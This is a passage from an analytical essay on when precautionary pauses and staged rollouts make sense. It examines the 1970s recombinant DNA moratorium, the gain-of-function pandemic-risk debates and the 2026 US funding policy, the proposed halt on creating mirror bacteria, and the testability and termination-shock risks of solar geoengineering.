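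The NIH made major revisions to the guidelines in 1978 and 1980, and smaller ones as often as every quarter. By 1981, researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment. At first, both a local committee and an NIH office had to review every permitted experiment before it started. After November 1980, about 97% of these experiments no longer needed federal registration or review. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reports that the NIH's advisory committee voted in July 1981 to exempt work with K-12 and a few other hosts.

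The NIH lowered the barriers as evidence of safety accumulated, which is roughly how staging should work. But the evidence wasn't the only influence, since the people who wanted looser rules also had strong commercial reasons. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi also describes a breach of the guidelines at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone insulin.

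Central review also had some value. One application failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin, and the advisory committee noticed the omission. Relying on local committees made such omissions more likely to go unnoticed.

### Wise pause or needless alarm?

James Watson signed the 1974 letter but soon turned against it. Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". The feared epidemic never came, and by 1977 even some of the scientists who had asked for the pause thought they had exaggerated the danger.

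The fears may still have been reasonable in 1974. Scientists knew that SV40 caused tumors in hamsters, that *E. coli* lived in the gut and that bacteria could exchange plasmids. They didn't know that genes often move between species in nature, so artificial combinations looked more novel than they were. They also didn't know that plant and animal genes are structured differently from bacterial genes, which makes bacteria unlikely to use them by accident.

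Scientists had some reason for reassurance at the time, since they had already worked with mutant organisms and found them unusually feeble (Grace 2015, *The Asilomar Conference*). Grace also thinks the conference participants probably lacked some of the expertise they needed, including bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease. Researchers could have fed ordinary K-12 to volunteers in 1971 without splicing any genes. They were already considering the hazards that year, when, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, about eighty people discussed them until midnight at a summer school in Sicily.

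People learned very little about the danger from the moratorium itself, though it is usually defended as a way to gain information. The Falmouth meeting took place more than two years after the moratorium ended, and the polyoma results appeared two years after the meeting. The NIH didn't publish the details of a formal risk assessment program until 1979. Spending on research contracts to assess the risks peaked at just over half a million dollars in 1978, which seems small for a danger that had stopped experiments around the world.

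The pause mainly gave researchers time to agree on rules. Before it, they handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. Many of the new molecular biologists had little training in handling dangerous microbes. Without the letter, some of them would probably have put tumor-virus genes into *E. coli* under those conditions. If the danger had been real, people would have been most exposed to it during that period.

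The harm done by the pause is harder to estimate. The activist group Science for the People wanted a slow approach for five or ten years. Its *Gene Implantation* argues that the benefits would be worth just as much if they arrived in 25 years instead of 20, but that can't be right if they include medical treatments.

Suppose recombinant DNA would eventually save 10,000 lives a year and the moratorium delayed everything by seven months. About 5,800 people would then have died because of the pause. It would still have been worthwhile if it removed, for example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that killed more than 5.8 million people. The real delay was probably shorter, because the letter allowed many experiments to continue. If it was only a month, removing the same chance of an epidemic that killed more than about 830,000 people would have been enough. The figures are invented, but they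 suggest that a short, narrow pause was sensible in 1974, while a ten-year one would have needed much better evidence of danger.

Another view is that the moratorium succeeded because conditions were unusually favorable. Grace lists the cooperation of funding bodies and the size of the field among the factors that seemed to matter. The NIH paid for the vast majority of American recombinant DNA research and could withhold money from anyone who broke the guidelines. These conditions help explain why the rules mostly held, but they don't show whether stopping was a good idea, because a small field can also agree on a pointless pause.

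A group that writes its own rules can also choose ones that suit its members. The decision-makers at Asilomar were mostly scientists who wanted to use the technology, and they excluded military uses and human genetic engineering from the discussion. Campos's *From recombinant DNA to AI* recounts that protesters at a 1976 hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up a sign reading "No recombination without representation!" Laboratory tests of how likely an infection was couldn't settle how much risk a laboratory's neighbors should have to accept for the sake of research.

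### Why a short halt and stages made sense

Most importantly, researchers could study the danger without running the full risk. They could feed a weakened bacterium to volunteers, use a mouse virus in place of a human one, and calculate the effects of an insulin-producing microbe on paper. If the only way to test Pollack's fear had been to release the bacteria and count cancers twenty years later, researchers would have learned nothing useful from a short moratorium. They would have had to choose between a much longer halt and proceeding without knowing the risk.

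Weakened host bacteria also made it possible to limit the first stage. The original plan used ordinary gut bacteria, which can multiply and spread, so a small experiment might not have stayed small. A halt that gave people time to develop and adopt weakened hosts therefore had a clear purpose, even before anyone knew how large the danger was.

The letter also stopped only the experiments that looked most dangerous, and it set up a meeting to decide what to do next. This limited the harm from being wrong and preserved most of the option value of waiting. A halt on all genetic research until it was proved safe would have had no obvious end, since no experiment can prove that recombinant DNA will never do harm.

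These reasons apply much less outside the laboratory. In 1981 the guidelines still prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment, although the NIH could grant exceptions. The reassuring evidence about K-12 depended on the strain's weakness, so it had little bearing on organisms designed to survive in a field.

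## Whether one trial can cause the full harm: gain-of-function research and mirror life

Researchers could test recombinant bacteria fairly safely because they could weaken the host bacteria first, but they can't do that when an experiment is meant to find out whether a germ could become more dangerous. Such an experiment succeeds only if it produces a more dangerous germ, and if that germ spreads from person to person, one infected laboratory worker could start an epidemic.

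The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that the term "gain-of-function research" broadly covers any genetic change that gives an organism new traits or strengthens existing ones, and that most such changes are uncontroversial. The dispute is about a small group of experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat.

### The H5N1 experiments

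By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a human pandemic and which genetic changes would be warning signs.

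In December 2011, a U.S. biosecurity advisory board asked both teams to leave important details out of their papers. The following month, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments and later extended it to about a year. The board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and *Nature* and *Science* published the papers in May and June 2012.

As with recombinant DNA, scientists imposed this moratorium on themselves. But they mainly wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their rules, and they had no plan to find out how likely an escape was. When the pause ended in January 2013, nobody knew much more about that risk.

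### The funding pause and the reviews

Several accidents in 2014 renewed the dispute. In one, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that it had sent another laboratory a sample of a mild bird flu contaminated with H5N1. Nobody was infected, but the people handling the sample had not known it contained H5N1.

The U.S. pause on new funding for such work began that October. It initially covered 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system in which a panel reviewed each such proposal before funding.

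The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, so it had little influence on most pathogen research. It also worked largely in private. GAO, the auditing office of the U.S. Congress, found that the department's reviews generally assess the pathogen, the experiment and the proposed safeguards, but the department doesn't always share key information about the reviews with the public. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge how good the reviews are.

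A broader policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and, in the meantime, suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. Reason (2025) reports that the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a leading critic of such research, called the order a "major step", while others were disappointed that it didn't ban the funding immediately. In July 2025, NIH announced that it was suspending 40 projects.

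### The risk from one year in one laboratory

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby made the best-known estimate of the danger in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads widely.

The first figure comes from records of American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. The second comes from models of how flu outbreaks begin.

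| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The infection spreads widely | 5% | 60% |
| A pandemic, per laboratory-year | 0.01% | 0.12% |

They then multiplied the chance of a pandemic by its possible death toll, which they put at up to 1.4 billion. About that many people would die if a third of the world caught a virus as deadly as H5N1 had been in confirmed cases. They calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

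The chance that an infection spreads widely varies so much because it depends on how contagious the virus is. In the simplest model of an outbreak, each infected person infects *R* others on average. If *R* is above 1, a single case grows into a large outbreak with probability 1 − 1/*R*, which is about 5% when *R* is 1.05 and 60% when *R* is 2.5. If *R* is 1 or less, the outbreak always dies out. A modest difference in contagiousness can therefore change the risk greatly, and nobody can measure how contagious a virus is in people without infecting them.

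On these figures, ten laboratories working for ten years would have between a 1% and an 11% chance of causing a pandemic. Allowing only one laboratory to do the work would cut that chance by about nine-tenths, but a pandemic that did start would be just as large. This is the main difference from the earlier pilot, in which a tenth of the exposure did a tenth of the damage. That pilot also gave people a warning they could survive. Someone who goes only by expected deaths might see no difference, since a tenth of the chance of a disaster and a disaster a tenth the size have the same expected deaths.

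A laboratory might still get a warning. On these estimates, between 40% and 95% of infections would end without spreading widely, and one such infection would be an excellent reason to stop. But the first infection may have as much as a 60% chance of causing a pandemic, so nobody should rely on getting a warning first.

A good safety record provides much less information. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic to rule out, with 95% confidence, a yearly risk above 0.01% per laboratory.

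### Fouchier's estimate

Fouchier replied in 2015, estimating that his own laboratory would cause less than one pandemic every 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one every 800 to 10,000 laboratory-years, roughly, a risk between 3 million and 40 million times higher.

Part of the difference comes from which laboratories' accidents are counted. The infections in the American records came from bacteria and a fungus, not viruses, and Fouchier argued that they were a poor guide to the risk in a laboratory with much stronger protection. His staff worked behind extra barriers and were vaccinated against flu, and doctors could treat or isolate anyone exposed. Fouchier also noted that a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people.

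These are good reasons to think Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures were too high for his laboratory. Their highest death toll is also doubtful, because the H5N1 death rate is based on confirmed cases, which probably leave out many mild infections, and because making a virus more contagious may also make it less deadly. It wouldn't be very surprising if the true risk were a hundred times smaller than their low estimate.

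But getting from there to one in 33 billion requires multiplying many small chances, which gives the right answer only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has six safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all six fail together one time in a million. But if a single mistake gets past all of them one time in 10,000, for example because nobody knows that a sample contains a dangerous virus, the overall chance of failure is about a hundred times as high. The CDC's contaminated sample shows that such mistakes happen.

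The calculation could also be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's reasoning is mistaken, and the risk in that case is 0.01% a year, the overall risk is about one in a million a year, which is still small but about 33,000 times his estimate. No safety record could confirm a figure as low as his, because that would take about 100 billion laboratory-years without a pandemic.

History also suggests that the risk is much larger, at least across all laboratories. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one of them before health officials stopped the outbreak. In 1977, a flu strain that had disappeared in the 1950s came back almost unchanged and spread around the world. Many scientists suspect that a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident released it. These cases don't give us a yearly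 risk, because none of the viruses came from gain-of-function experiments and laboratories have improved since then, but they make it hard to believe that the risk is negligible everywhere.

The origin of COVID-19 would be important evidence here, but people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals. The calculations above don't depend on the answer.

### The Gryphon assessment

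The company Gryphon Scientific produced the most thorough assessment, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), for the U.S. government during the funding pause. Gryphon estimated how much more dangerous each type of modified virus would be than its natural relatives. It mostly avoided estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic because there were too few data on human error in laboratories.

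Many modifications added little to the danger of working with the natural virus, but some could add a great deal, such as those that made a virus more transmissible or helped it evade people's existing immunity. The government's biosecurity board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research might need extra oversight.

This is good evidence for a narrow halt over a broad one, but it doesn't show whether even the narrow halt is worthwhile. A tenfold increase in risk matters a lot if the original risk is one in 10,000 and hardly at all if it is one in 10 billion. The pause taught people something useful but left the largest disagreement unresolved.

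### What the experiments could save

In an interview with the political scientist Mounk, Lipsitch explains that the researchers aim to identify the genetic properties that allow a virus to cause a pandemic, so people can recognize dangerous viruses in nature. Governments could then cull infected birds sooner or start preparing a vaccine. The CDC drew up a list of worrying H5N1 mutations, based partly on the ferret studies, and such lists help scientists decide which new samples deserve attention.

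The benefit is limited in practice. A mutation that matters in one strain may do nothing in another, and many dangerous strains circulate where nobody is collecting samples. Vaccine makers also don't need to predict a virus if they can respond quickly. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020.

Scientists can get much of the same knowledge from safer research, such as comparing natural strains, using computer models, or studying parts of a virus that can't cause an infection by themselves. These methods don't fully replace the disputed experiments, because scientists need to study a whole virus to be certain how its parts work together. Gryphon also found that some gain-of-function work had benefits that were hard to get in other ways, notably in making flu vaccine strains grow well enough for manufacturers. A halt limited to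 experiments that could help a deadly virus spread would leave most of that vaccine work alone.

To see how large the benefit would have to be, suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a natural flu pandemic that kills 20 million people. The expected toll is then 400,000 deaths a year. Also suppose ten laboratories do the disputed research.

| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | Deaths from ten laboratories each year | How much the research must cut the natural toll |
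|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million | 14 million | More than it possibly could |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| 0.0006 (one pandemic in 33 billion years) | 0.006 | Almost nothing |

If Fouchier is right, nearly any benefit would justify the experiments. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate, the experiments would have to prevent one in twenty deaths from natural flu pandemics, and these would have to be deaths that safer research couldn't prevent. That seems unlikely for experiments meant to make a virus more contagious. For research on a less contagious germ, the expected deaths are far lower, so a much smaller benefit would be enough.

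### The 2026 policy

The new policy took more than 14 months instead of 120 days. The government released U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on July 28. It bars federal money for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of causing one, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which according to a footnote includes creating mirror organisms
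- weakening immune responses or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- bringing back an extinct or eradicated agent

If research only might lead to such an outcome, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. The board normally has 90 days to respond, but it can review urgent work in an emergency within 30. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, quotes the NIH director as writing that agencies can no longer grade their own homework.

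The policy replaces a list of pathogens with a judgment about risk. It excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, much as Hopster's minimum standard of plausibility would. Research done only on computers is mostly exempt, although a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

Scientists who unexpectedly get a prohibited result must stop and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize or report it, they and their institutions can lose their current funding and up to five years of future federal life sciences funding. Institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant privately funded work. But the government says it would need further legislation to stop all such research, so this is a halt on funding rather than a complete ban. A Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would create a separate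 Life Sciences Research Security Board.

Even Lipsitch, who wanted stricter rules, told *Science* that the ways agencies could carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. She adds that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will show, which is why they do it. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the country should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of risking a halt to research that could detect, prevent and treat disease.

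The suspended projects give these critics some support. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 involve tuberculosis, which usually spreads slowly and can be treated with antibiotics. Others study antibodies and don't use a pathogen directly. A laboratory worker's tuberculosis infection would be serious, but health officials would normally have months to find and treat the worker's contacts. The case for stopping work that might make tuberculosis drug-resistant is stronger, though even then the slow spread would help officials contain it. The argument that one accident could do all the damage applies to a contagious new flu virus, but it doesn't justify treating every pathogen the same way.

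The policy is also unclear about trade-offs. According to its opening, some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but according to a footnote, readers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to new treatments. An agency could cite the opening to reject a study or the footnote to approve it.

Much now depends on guidance from the agencies, for which the policy sets two different deadlines. One passage gives them 120 days, which ended on November 17, and another gives them 180, until mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for researchers, still had the policy under future changes and included no NIH guidance on it. NIH was keeping the flagged projects on hold until it had set its own requirements. Some scientists have therefore waited more than sixteen months to learn whether they can continue, even though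 the pause was supposed to last only until there was a new policy. A moratorium needs both a condition for ending it and someone with the time and authority to end it.

NIH is also rewriting its wider safety rules. A draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate, extend oversight to all biological hazards and drop requirements for low-risk work. This approach is closer to staged deployment than the funding ban is, and it is probably the better model for most of the research the ban might cover by accident.

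### What mirror bacteria are

Mirror life is a much more extreme case. Many molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left hand and a right hand. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA has a right-handed sugar in its backbone. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each. Its internal chemistry would work the same way, but many of its molecules would not fit those of ordinary organisms.

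Nobody has made mirror life, which Ireland (2026) describes as strictly hypothetical in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to develop it in the next 10 to 30 years.

In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against ever creating mirror bacteria. Adamala had earlier worked towards a mirror cell herself. The group mainly feared that immune systems would not recognize the bacteria properly. People, animals and plants all rely to some extent on immune defenses that identify and destroy germs largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause a fatal infection by growing inside a body that couldn't stop it, even if it had none of the special abilities that make ordinary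 germs dangerous.

Mirror bacteria might also survive outdoors. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and the microbes that eat bacteria might digest them poorly. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they could spread through soil and water and infect many species.

An established population of mirror bacteria would be worse than a flu pandemic, which declines as people become immune and mostly affects a few species. The bacteria might keep infecting people, crops and wild animals indefinitely. The ruin argument did not clearly apply to genetically modified crops, because something can spread everywhere without causing ruin, but there is at least a specific reason to fear that mirror bacteria could do both.

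### Whether anyone could test them safely

The fear could still be mistaken. A mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food that bacteria use also comes in the wrong form for it. It might grow too slowly to do much harm, and some immune defenses might still work against it. Nobody can check these possibilities by observation, because no mirror bacterium exists.

Scientists can study parts of the question without making a mirror organism. Mirror proteins and other mirror molecules can't reproduce, so a small sample can do little harm. Researchers could use them to learn how well immune systems respond to mirror material. A strong response would make the main argument for a halt much weaker, while a weak response would add support to it.

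But such tests could probably never show that the whole organism was safe. A reassuring result in human cells would not show what happens in frogs or wheat, and results from one strain might not apply to another. To learn more, somebody would eventually have to make the organism.

Adamala and colleagues considered weakening mirror bacteria, as researchers had done with *E. coli*, but rejected the idea. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless strong evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. A safeguard might fail, and another laboratory could use knowledge gained from the weakened bacteria to make a version without safeguards. Researchers also knew a great deal about ordinary *E. coli* before they altered it, but they would have no natural relative to compare with the first weakened mirror bacterium.

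### What a halt would give up

Stopping this early would probably sacrifice very little. Mirror molecules may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues wanted that work to continue. The U.S. policy likewise names only the creation of mirror organisms, not mirror molecules.

The main loss from a halt might be a cheaper way of producing large mirror molecules, since mirror bacteria could perhaps serve as factories for them. If this would save 10,000 lives a year and a halt delayed it by 20 years, the halt would lead to 200,000 deaths. If a release would kill a billion people, the halt would still be worthwhile if it avoided more than a 0.02% chance of one. Many people would struggle to be confident that the chance is lower. The required chance would be much higher if a release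 would kill only a few thousand people, so the argument still depends on good reasons to think a release would be catastrophic.

An early halt also avoids much of Collingridge's problem. No company sells products made by mirror bacteria, and no patients depend on them. In twenty years, factories might be using mirror bacteria, and their investors might have strong reasons to dispute any evidence of danger.

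### Is a ban premature?

In 2025 John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told *Nature* that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a terrible idea. There is less agreement on what to do about it. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Others think it is too early for a ban, according to 虎嗅网, which also notes that no government has yet passed a law against the research.

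If mirror bacteria are decades away, waiting would let people learn more before they need to decide. Rules written now may also cover the wrong things. A vague ban could deter funders from supporting mirror medicines, much as the rules on dangerous pathogens seem to have caught some harmless antibody studies.

Option value doesn't favor delaying a ban, though, because a ban is much easier to undo than a release. Waiting makes sense only if people can tell when they are about to lose the chance to stop. They might not be able to, because many steps towards a mirror cell are useful for other reasons, and scientists could get close without anyone deciding to make one.

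This makes it difficult to choose where the halt should begin. One much-discussed example is a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could help chemists produce mirror medicines, but it would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror bacterium. Banning only the finished organism would give up the fewest benefits but might come too late, while banning every step that could contribute would be safer but would also stop work that is harmless by itself and could benefit patients.

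A reasonable compromise would be to ban the creation of mirror organisms now but let work on mirror molecules continue, with a review before any step that would make a complete organism much easier to build. Governments could choose those steps in advance, like the triggers in an adaptive plan. The steps would need to be well short of a living mirror cell, since the first such cell might be enough to cause the harm.

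## Whether deployment can be scaled up slowly and reversed: solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It looks well suited to staged deployment because, unlike creating a mirror bacterium, it can easily be done in small amounts. Operators could put a little of a cooling substance into the air, monitor the effects, and then add more or stop. People disagree about whether a small amount would reveal the harms they fear, and whether a large program could stop safely.

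Scientists have studied stratospheric aerosol injection more than any other method. Aircraft would release sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather, where the gas turns into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions do the same thing. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, and the planet was about 0.5°C cooler the following year. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so a program would have to keep replacing them. It also wouldn't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would continue to acidify.

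Researchers can use computer models to study the effects of solar geoengineering without releasing anything. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) provides regional projections for this purpose. But models' estimates of how much cooling a given amount of sulfur would produce differ by about a factor of two, according to *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026). About 40% of the difference comes from uncertainty about how the resulting droplets form and grow, which laboratory work can't resolve by itself.

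Gruener's organization, Reflective, wants to narrow these gaps in phases based on clinical trials. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* gives the costs:

| Phase | Sulfur dioxide released | What people would learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and laboratory work | None | How far existing evidence goes | $30–75 million |
| Small outdoor experiments | About 10 tonnes at a time | How droplets form and grow | $70–150 million |
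| Large outdoor experiment | About 25,000 tonnes in a season | How droplets spread and fall out | $270 million–1.14 billion |
| Monitored cooling | Up to millions of tonnes a year | How the climate responds | No estimate |

The outdoor experiments would do very little harm. Reflective calculates that a ten-tonne release would change the temperature by at most a hundred-thousandth of a degree. Its *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* points out that even the large experiment would use only a twelfth of what the Ruang volcano in Indonesia released in 2024, and that eruption had no measurable effect on the climate. But because their effects would be so small, neither experiment can show what the method would do to rainfall. People would learn that only during deployment, the last phase.

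### What a small release can show

In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that only full-scale use of solar geoengineering could test the climate's response. They accepted that researchers could use aircraft to test nozzles and observe the first hours of a plume. But in a continuing program, new sulfur would make the existing droplets larger and therefore less effective at cooling. Researchers could observe this only by adding sulfur to an existing cloud, which would not stay in one place. Even sulfur released over the Arctic would cool the air as far south as Cairo.

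Their other reason was that a small release would affect temperature and rainfall less than they already vary from year to year. Volcanoes released about 1.5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide in 2008 and 2 million in 2009, and nobody could detect an effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues thought a useful test would need a large release that lasted about a decade. In climate models, releasing 5 million tonnes a year cooled the planet but also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people.

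One of the four, the philosopher Martin Bunzl, contrasts this with vaccines. Geoengineering Monitor's *Why geoengineering is untested and untestable* quotes him saying that researchers can test a vaccine on one person without putting everyone else at risk. His point is a serious problem for Reflective's comparison with clinical trials, because a monitored cooling phase would affect the whole world and leave no control group.

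MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a test well below full scale could still be informative. They repeatedly dimmed and brightened the sun in a climate model and looked for changes in temperature and rain that followed the same rhythm. Natural variations average out over a long test, so the number of years it needs is roughly:

years = 1/(*s* × *u* × *e*)²

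Here *u* is the strength of the test, in watts of sunlight per square meter, and *e* is the acceptable error as a share of the effect. The remaining term, *s*, measures how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. In their model, it is 0.83 for global temperature and 0.27 for rain over India. For comparison, it would take about 3.7 watts to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide. Their formula gives these times:

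| What people want to measure | Test at 1 watt | Test at 0.5 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, to within 25% | 23 years | 93 years |
| Rain over India, to within 50% | 55 years | 220 years |
| Rain over India, to within 25% | 220 years | 880 years |

Some useful knowledge would come sooner. MacMynowski and colleagues found that ten years at 0.4 watts per square meter could rule out, with 90% confidence, a temperature response far above the measured one. But Robock's side seems to be right about regional rainfall, because a government can't wait 55 years for a rough estimate of the effect on the monsoon.

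The delay would be shorter for very large harms. By the same method, a test at 0.5 watts would take about 150 years to detect the predicted change in Indian rain with 95% confidence, but only six years if the real change were five times as large. A slow ramp-up could therefore warn people of a collapse in the monsoon, but probably not of a moderate decline that still ruins many farmers.

These figures come from one model, which dims the sun instead of adding droplets and so leaves out problems such as damage to the ozone layer. Short pulses also exaggerate the effect on rain. For the same change in global temperature, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times as much with two-year pulses as over the long term. A steady program may therefore weaken the Asian monsoon less than its weakness after Pinatubo suggests. But no short test could reveal slow changes in ocean currents.

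Monitoring would also require better instruments. Participants in a workshop for the European Space Agency concluded that the current observing system is not good enough to monitor the main effects of aerosol injection or to detect small or uncoordinated releases. Reflective wants new systems working three to five years before its large experiment, so that researchers know what conditions are normal.

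### Termination shock

Greenhouse gases could keep building up while the droplets hid their effect. If a program offsetting 1.5°C of warming suddenly stopped, the droplets would soon be gone and much of the hidden warming would arrive quickly, which is called termination shock. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) reports that about half of the temperature response to a sudden change comes within a decade. That would be about 0.75°C here, compared with a peak of about 0.5°C per decade in a scenario with very high emissions and no geoengineering. Farmers and wildlife would have much less time to adapt.

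Parker and Irvine take termination shock seriously but think people exaggerate how likely it is. It would happen only if a program producing a lot of cooling stopped suddenly and stayed off for a long time. Suddenly stopping a program that offset only 0.4°C would add about 0.2°C of warming over the next decade, which they treat as roughly the limit of what is acceptable. A larger program could shut down gradually, but keeping to the same rate would take 50 years for each degree of cooling.

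If an accident interrupted deployment, there would be some time to make repairs or for another country to take over before temperatures rose much, because about 92% of the droplets would remain after a month and about half after eight months. Parker and Irvine estimate that even a very large program would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. They calculate that the United States or China could lose 70% of its economy and still maintain the cooling for less than 1% of what remained.

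This is a good answer to the fear that terrorists or a regional war could cause a termination shock, as long as countries actually build the backup systems. It doesn't help much if a nuclear war or pandemic disables every capable country at once. Rapid warming would then make it harder for the survivors to recover.

Backup systems could also prevent people from stopping the program when they have good reason to. If several powerful countries can each continue it, a poor country that suffers from it can't end it alone. Parker and Irvine acknowledge this problem, but reply that tests and a slow ramp-up would probably expose any harm worse than termination shock before the program became too large to stop suddenly.

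That seems plausible for a collapse of the monsoon but not for a moderate decline. In MacMynowski's model, 0.4°C of lasting cooling would take about 0.5 watts. A program that grew just fast enough to offset new warming of 0.2°C per decade would reach 0.4°C after 20 years, but measuring its effect on Indian rain would take many more decades. Stronger pulses could give faster results without building up as much cooling, but they would distort the effect on rain. People would therefore learn about many of the regional harms only after it was no longer safe to stop suddenly, which is a physical version of Collingridge's dilemma.

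### Arguments for a halt

In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include almost every country except the United States, agreed that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity should take place without an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small studies in controlled settings. The decision works like a moratorium but isn't legally binding.

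The non-use agreement that a group of academics proposed in 2022 is stricter, because it would ban even small outdoor experiments. Hundreds of researchers signed it, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Supporters argue that nobody can know the regional effects well enough in advance, that no existing institution could control the planet's temperature fairly, and that the prospect of a technical solution would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Better science could resolve the first objection but not the second, since small countries would still have no say in decisions that affect their rainfall.

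In 2023, African environment ministers called for a global mechanism to prevent the use of solar geoengineering. They have a strong claim to be heard, because many Africans depend on rain-fed farming and few of their governments could run a program themselves. But Africans are also among the people with the most to lose from warming, so a halt would carry serious risks for them too.

Researchers have also argued that international law weighs against using solar geoengineering (University of Amsterdam, *Precaution means non-use*, 2026). But precaution applies to the dangers of warming too, so their conclusion holds only if the dangers of use are judged to be either worse than those of warming or better supported by evidence.

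Malm (2022), in *The Future Is the Termination Shock*, objects to solar geoengineering as a whole, arguing that it would relieve the symptoms of the climate crisis and leave the causes alone. That is true, but doctors often treat symptoms while they deal with a cause. The objection is much stronger if treating the symptoms makes people less willing to address the cause.

### Arguments for research

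Many supporters of solar geoengineering research oppose deploying the technology now. Gruener writes that if the research shows aerosol injection is a bad idea, Reflective's plan will have succeeded. ARIA, a British government research agency, argues that properly judging which cooling methods are feasible or controllable requires physical data, some of which may have to come from small outdoor experiments.

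A halt on research could remove the option of monitored cooling, even if the halt were lifted when warming became severe, because the necessary research takes so long. Reflective estimates that reaching an informed decision about whether to start monitored cooling would take at least ten years and $370 million. MacMynowski and colleagues warned that if people want the option by 2050, they would have to begin larger tests decades earlier or decide without enough information.

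Research might also protect countries that never want to use the technology, because they would need to know what someone else's program was doing to them. Large governments are a more realistic concern than a lone billionaire. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that states and companies increasingly seem to be seeking a strategic advantage from geoengineering while the rules lag behind.

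### Does research lead to use?

Opponents and internal disputes stopped the two best-known early projects before they released anything, which suggests that small experiments don't lead easily to deployment.

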